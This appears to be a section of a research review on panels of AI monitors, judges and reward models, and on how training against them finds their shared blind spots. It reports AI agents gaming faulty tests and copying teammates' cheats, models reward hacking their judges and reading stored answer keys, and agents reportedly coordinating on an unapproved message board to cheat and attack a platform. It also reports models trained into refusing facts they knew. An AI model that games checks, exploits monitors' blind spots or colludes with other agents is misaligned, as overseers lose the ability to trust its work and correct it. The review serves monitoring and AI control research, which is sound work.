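The closest test of varied monitors on realistic work is *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Apollo took records of real coding sessions and used a language model to insert failures into them, such as an exposed password or an unauthorised deletion. Sixteen models rated the severity of the failure in 2,904 of these records from 1 to 10. The reference scores came from a more elaborate grading process that used information about what the failure was.

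Averaging scores from different models matched the reference better than averaging repeated scores from one model. Averaging repeated runs cancels a model's random variation but not its usual leniency or severity. Claude models, for example, tended to give low scores and Gemini 2.5 Flash high ones. Averaging the scores of two cheap models often did better than a single run of an expensive one.

Two cases illustrate how this affects combining scores. In one, an agent asked only to fix a bug and write tests ran a full production process and made data changes that were hard to reverse. In the other, an agent saved a website token to a file, but that kind of token is public by design. The last row is the average of the three models' scores.

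| | Unauthorised production run | Public token |
|---|---|---|
| Reference score | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| Average of the three models | 6 | 3.7 |

GPT-5.5 gave both the harmless action and the serious one a 7, so no threshold on its score alone can separate them. A developer who stops any action that at least one model rates 7 or higher will stop both. Averaging the models' scores and setting the threshold at 5 stops only the serious one.

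The right threshold depends on the panel. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the production run 2, partly because the bug fix was correct and the system was internal. A panel of Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 would rate it 4 on average, so a threshold of 5 would miss it. Under the any-flag rule, if all models share one threshold, the model that rates most severely usually determines whether the panel flags an action. A developer can avoid this by setting each model's threshold separately, for instance so that they all flag the same share of harmless actions.

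The models' errors were strongly correlated within the Claude and GPT families, reaching 0.78 between Claude models and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but not within the Gemini family. The best groups of two and three all combined models from different developers, but their advantage was small. On a scale where 1 means a monitor ranks the records exactly as the reference does, Opus 4.8 alone scored 0.90 and the best group of three scored 0.92. Using the group roughly doubled the price, from $0.42 to $0.89 per record. Apollo Research chose the best groups using the same records it tested them on, so the true advantage may be smaller.

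Language models also produced the reference scores, so an error they shared with the monitors would look like a correct judgement. Apollo's staff agreed with the reference in 99 of the 100 cases they checked by hand. The test measured how well scores matched, not how often all the monitors missed the same failure. *Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control* found in 2026 that groups of varied monitors were better at detection than equally expensive groups of identical ones.

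Clear-cut cases can make shared misses look rarer than they are. *EvilGenie* (2025) tested whether language models acting as judges notice cheating on programming problems. On unambiguous problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and had no known misses. But many of the judges missed cheating on the same ambiguous problem, which contained a faulty test. This is only one problem, and the researchers consider the case debatable, but a test set without such cases would have shown almost no overlap in the judges' misses.

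### How optimisation finds the shared blind spot

The panels so far judged work that had not been tailored to them, but a model rewarded for passing a panel has an incentive to tailor its work to that panel.

Suppose again that each monitor misses 10% of violations, and that half of those misses fall in a shared blind spot covering 5% of all violations. Suppose also that a model earns a reward for a violation only if every monitor misses it. With one monitor, half of the rewarded violations are in the blind spot. With three, 99.7% are, because almost nothing else gets past all of them. A larger panel therefore reduces the number of rewarded violations, but nearly all of the remaining rewards train the model to use the blind spot.

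If training continues until 90% of the model's violations are ones that every monitor misses, a single monitor misses 90.5% of all violations, and a panel of any size misses at least 90%. The 5% measured before training no longer applies. The model may also commit fewer violations overall, since the panel still penalises the rest. The number of flagged actions falls whether the model commits fewer violations or shifts to ones the monitors miss, so that number alone cannot show how much of the improvement is real.

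The same thing happens on a smaller scale when a developer generates several answers and keeps the one a panel scores highest. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) models each judge's score as the answer's true quality plus an error, which has a part shared by all judges and a part specific to each judge. As with averaged monitor scores, adding judges shrinks only the individual part. With J judges, the variance v of the average score's error is the shared variance plus 1/J of the individual variance.

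If the errors follow a normal distribution or have thinner tails, and the judges don't share a bias toward high scores, the score of the best-scoring of K answers exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average. The table applies this formula to judges whose errors have a variance of 1, half of it shared.

| Judges | v | Limit, best of 100 answers | Limit, best of 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
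| 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 2.1 | 3.0 |

A panel with an unlimited number of judges choosing among 10,000 answers has the same upper limit on overstatement as one judge choosing among 100. Searching through more answers can therefore cancel the panel's entire advantage, though the actual overstatement may be below the limit.

Disagreement among the judges does not reveal the error they share. Suppose an answer is worth 3 and every judge overrates it by 2. The scores are the same as if the answer were worth 5 and the judges were right. Afrin and Shihab prove that, without further assumptions, no calculation based only on the judges' scores can distinguish the two situations, so the developer needs evidence from outside the panel.

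Using a panel of judges had a modest benefit in a test on real models. A panel of five picked a correct answer to a mathematics problem 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average, and it overstated the quality of its choices less. No method of weighting the judges clearly beat a plain average. The model that wrote the answers was right only about 3% of the time, so the result may not hold for stronger models.

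### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers have studied optimisation against a panel most closely with reward models. A reward model is a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to score new answers. Developers use its score as the reward when they train a language model. If training goes on long enough, the score often keeps rising while the answers get worse, which is a form of reward hacking.

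Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained groups of five reward models that differed only in random seed. To avoid asking people about every answer, they let a much larger reward model stand in for human judgement. In half of the experiments, they also reversed 25% of its choices to imitate disagreement among people. They combined the five scores in three ways:

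- the average;
- the lowest score;
- the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

Using a group of reward models to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers improved final quality by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% when some choices were reversed. Quality never declined when the group used its lowest score or penalized disagreement. With a plain average, quality did decline when some choices were reversed, because one badly mistaken member can raise the average.

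In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules only reduced the decline on their own, but they prevented it completely when Coste and colleagues added a small penalty for moving away from the original model. Preventing it with a single reward model required a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered quality.

Models that differ so little are unlikely to have very different blind spots. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) therefore varied pretraining as well. They pretrained five language models on the same web text with different seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times on the task data, which gave them 25 reward models for each task and model size. They built some ensembles from reward models that shared pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning, and others from models with different pretraining.

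In one test, the reward models picked the best of several summaries. A larger reward model compared each chosen summary with one from the original model.

| Used to choose the summary | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining | 90% |

Differing pretraining helped more because fine-tuning data does not settle how to judge answers very different from it, so reward models rely on what they learned in pretraining. On familiar data, all 25 models were about equally accurate. On unfamiliar answers, models that shared their pretraining also shared its mistakes and overrated the answers that one of them had picked, while models with different pretraining gave those answers noticeably lower scores.

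The ensembles with different pretraining still failed to stop five kinds of reward hacking:

- An assistant wrote about half of its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the human comparisons were lists.
- Summaries became about twice as long.
- The same summaries copied passages about twice as long from the original text.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became very short.
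- The short summaries also left out numbers.

People had slightly preferred longer summaries that copied more, and every reward model extrapolated that preference far beyond the data. Very short summaries contain few claims that could be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that differences between ensemble members' scores are useful for borderline answers, but that training can lead a model to produce unfamiliar answers on which all members make the same mistake.

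Eisenstein and colleagues' results are less encouraging than those of Coste and colleagues, but probably a better guide to practice. Coste and colleagues measured quality with a simulated judge, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons for two of their three tasks and examined what the trained models wrote. Even their more varied ensembles consisted of models with the same architecture, trained on text from the same source.

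### Panels of models from different developers

A panel of models from several developers should be more varied than a single model evaluating itself. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics without showing it the right answers. Its reward depended on the probability an evaluator assigned to its answer being correct. When the model evaluated itself, accuracy rose from about 30% to above 90%, but with further training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write empty assurances that its answer must be right.

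They then averaged the judgements of four models: the Qwen model itself, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy collapsed again. The Qwen model found wrong solutions that most of the evaluators accepted.

This shows that using evaluators from different developers is not enough by itself. It is weaker evidence about panels in which any member can veto an answer. The experiment averaged the evaluators' scores, and averaging offered the least protection of the rules in Coste and colleagues' tests. One of the four evaluators was also the model being trained. If one evaluator rejected the wrong solutions that the others accepted, a veto might have delayed the collapse.

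Shared false alarms can also pass from a panel to the model it trains. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two models to answer factual questions or say that they did not know. Judges from four laboratories, set to a strict threshold, doubted correct answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time.

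The training questions included only twelve former-state capitals that the model had answered correctly, and a majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of those answers. After training, the two models refused to name 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known, none of which had appeared in training. The twelve verdicts caused these refusals, and when Yue and Vance changed only those verdicts by hand, one model's refusal rate rose from 5% to 90%. Overall accuracy and refusal rates looked normal, so a developer would have had to check this category separately to notice the problem.

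Missed errors did not spread as easily. When a judge accepted a wrong answer, the model usually memorised it for that question and did not make similar mistakes elsewhere. The exception was the form of an answer. In all eight runs, models trained with a judge that rewarded long answers also gave long answers to new questions. Similarly, most of the errors that survived in the reward-model ensembles concerned length or format. This suggests that the most dangerous errors for a whole panel to miss are those a model can exploit on any task, though nobody has tested whether the same is true of violations that monitors miss.

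### How contact creates correlation

Panel members can also come to share errors while they work. Vaid (2026) studied this in coding agents in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Each agent received a programming problem with one test that expected a wrong result, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test and told agents to report tasks they could not complete. Across 17 experiments, 20,111 agents submitted work, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna.

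Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read their teammates' earlier submissions, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

These figures come from live teams, in which the two groups of agents may have differed in other ways. Further experiments used prepared records to isolate the effect. When the record contained one accepted cheat, 96% of Luna agents cheated, compared with 44% when it contained none. The corresponding rates were 86% and 9% for GPT-4.1, and 58% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Cheating rose in all three models, but the size of the increase depended on the model and on how often its agents cheated without an example. In another experiment, telling lone agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests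 raised cheating to 30 of 68 cases.

A rough calculation shows how strongly failures can correlate when one agent sees another cheat. Suppose the first agent cheats 7% of the time, and the second cheats 94% of the time if it has seen the first one cheat and 4% of the time otherwise. Both then cheat in 6.6% of cases, and the correlation between their failures is about 0.76. If they worked separately and failed independently at the same overall rates, both would cheat in only 0.7% of cases.

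Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. When agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat went on to cheat. The rejected code still showed them a method that passed the test. The same warning from an honest agent worked much better before a cheat was marked as accepted, when 20% of agents copied it, than afterward, when 82% did.

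Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, without verdicts, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Most agents' neighbours had not been randomly assigned to cheat, so some of this gap may reflect problems that invited more cheating throughout a network. On the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

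One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. A mixed team might therefore include a member that resists a bad example. It may be hard to predict which one, because Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

A case at OpenAI shows that agents can make contact and fail together even when their developer runs them in separate environments. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that used an unapproved message board during an evaluation and coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents used the board to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined the attack, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation. Most of them ran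 the same model, and there was no comparison group without the board, so the case cannot show how much of their common behaviour came from contact.

### Which precautions researchers have tested

Four precautions follow from this evidence. Researchers have tested parts of each, but none of the experiments above tested them on a group of monitors while an agent trained to evade the group.

Measuring joint misses on known bad cases reveals problems that individual accuracy hides, as researchers have found with judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In about half of these shared errors, the judges said that two statements contradicted each other when they did not. A developer who finds such a pattern knows what an additional monitor should be good at.

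The cases must differ from those used to adjust the monitors. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that a judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code folders used to tune its instructions, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 projects. The developer also needs to repeat the measurement after training, because a model that has adapted will commit different violations.

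Which of a judge's misses a model will exploit first may be predictable. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiplied how often a model produced each kind of bad answer before training by how often the judge accepted it. The kind with the highest product was exploited first in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the first one correctly in only six. For a panel, the natural equivalent of that rate would be how often the whole panel accepts a bad answer, but Lyu and colleagues used only single judges. They also had to teach the model the bad answers beforehand, because it produced them too rarely by itself.

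**Monitors should not see one another's verdicts**, though the support for this is indirect. Vaid's experiments show that a verdict can change what other agents do, but those agents were writing code, not monitoring it. No experiment compared monitors that could see earlier verdicts with monitors that could not. Separating monitors would also block useful warnings, and it cannot remove errors they learned before they started work. The three medical judges, for example, were too strict in the same way without any contact.

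**Holding some monitors out of training** has worked for detecting reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues checked their trained models with PaLM 2 and with an evaluator trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models. PaLM 2, which had not been trained on those comparisons, revealed more cases in which further training made the answers worse. A held-out monitor should therefore be trained on different data.

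A held-out monitor loses value with use. A developer who trains many versions of a model and releases the one the monitor rates best is optimising against that monitor too, though with less pressure than in training. By Afrin and Shihab's formula, the limit on overstatement is half as large when choosing among 10 versions as when choosing among 10,000.

**Checks that are not language models can help.** Rentschler and Roberts provide the most direct test. They showed the evaluator the correct answers to some of the training problems. With answers to 10% of the problems, accuracy no longer collapsed, and with 1% it declined only slightly. This was far more effective than adding three more evaluators. But these were school mathematics problems, each with one known answer, and many of the actions that monitors judge have no single known answer.

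Automatic checks like these can also fail. Vaid's agents cheated because an automatic test was wrong. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, agents found stored copies of the expected answers and scored 100% on six sets of tests, compared with 35.3% to 88.9% in clean runs. Yue and Vance found that a simple comparison with an answer key rejected more than a third of the correct answers on one dataset, and that one model trained with this check declined to answer 70% of new questions.

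Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends combining human review, rule-based checks and judges with different training. It also recommends treating unanimity on unfamiliar cases as a possible warning sign. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. The advice is reasonable, but neither source has published a test of it.
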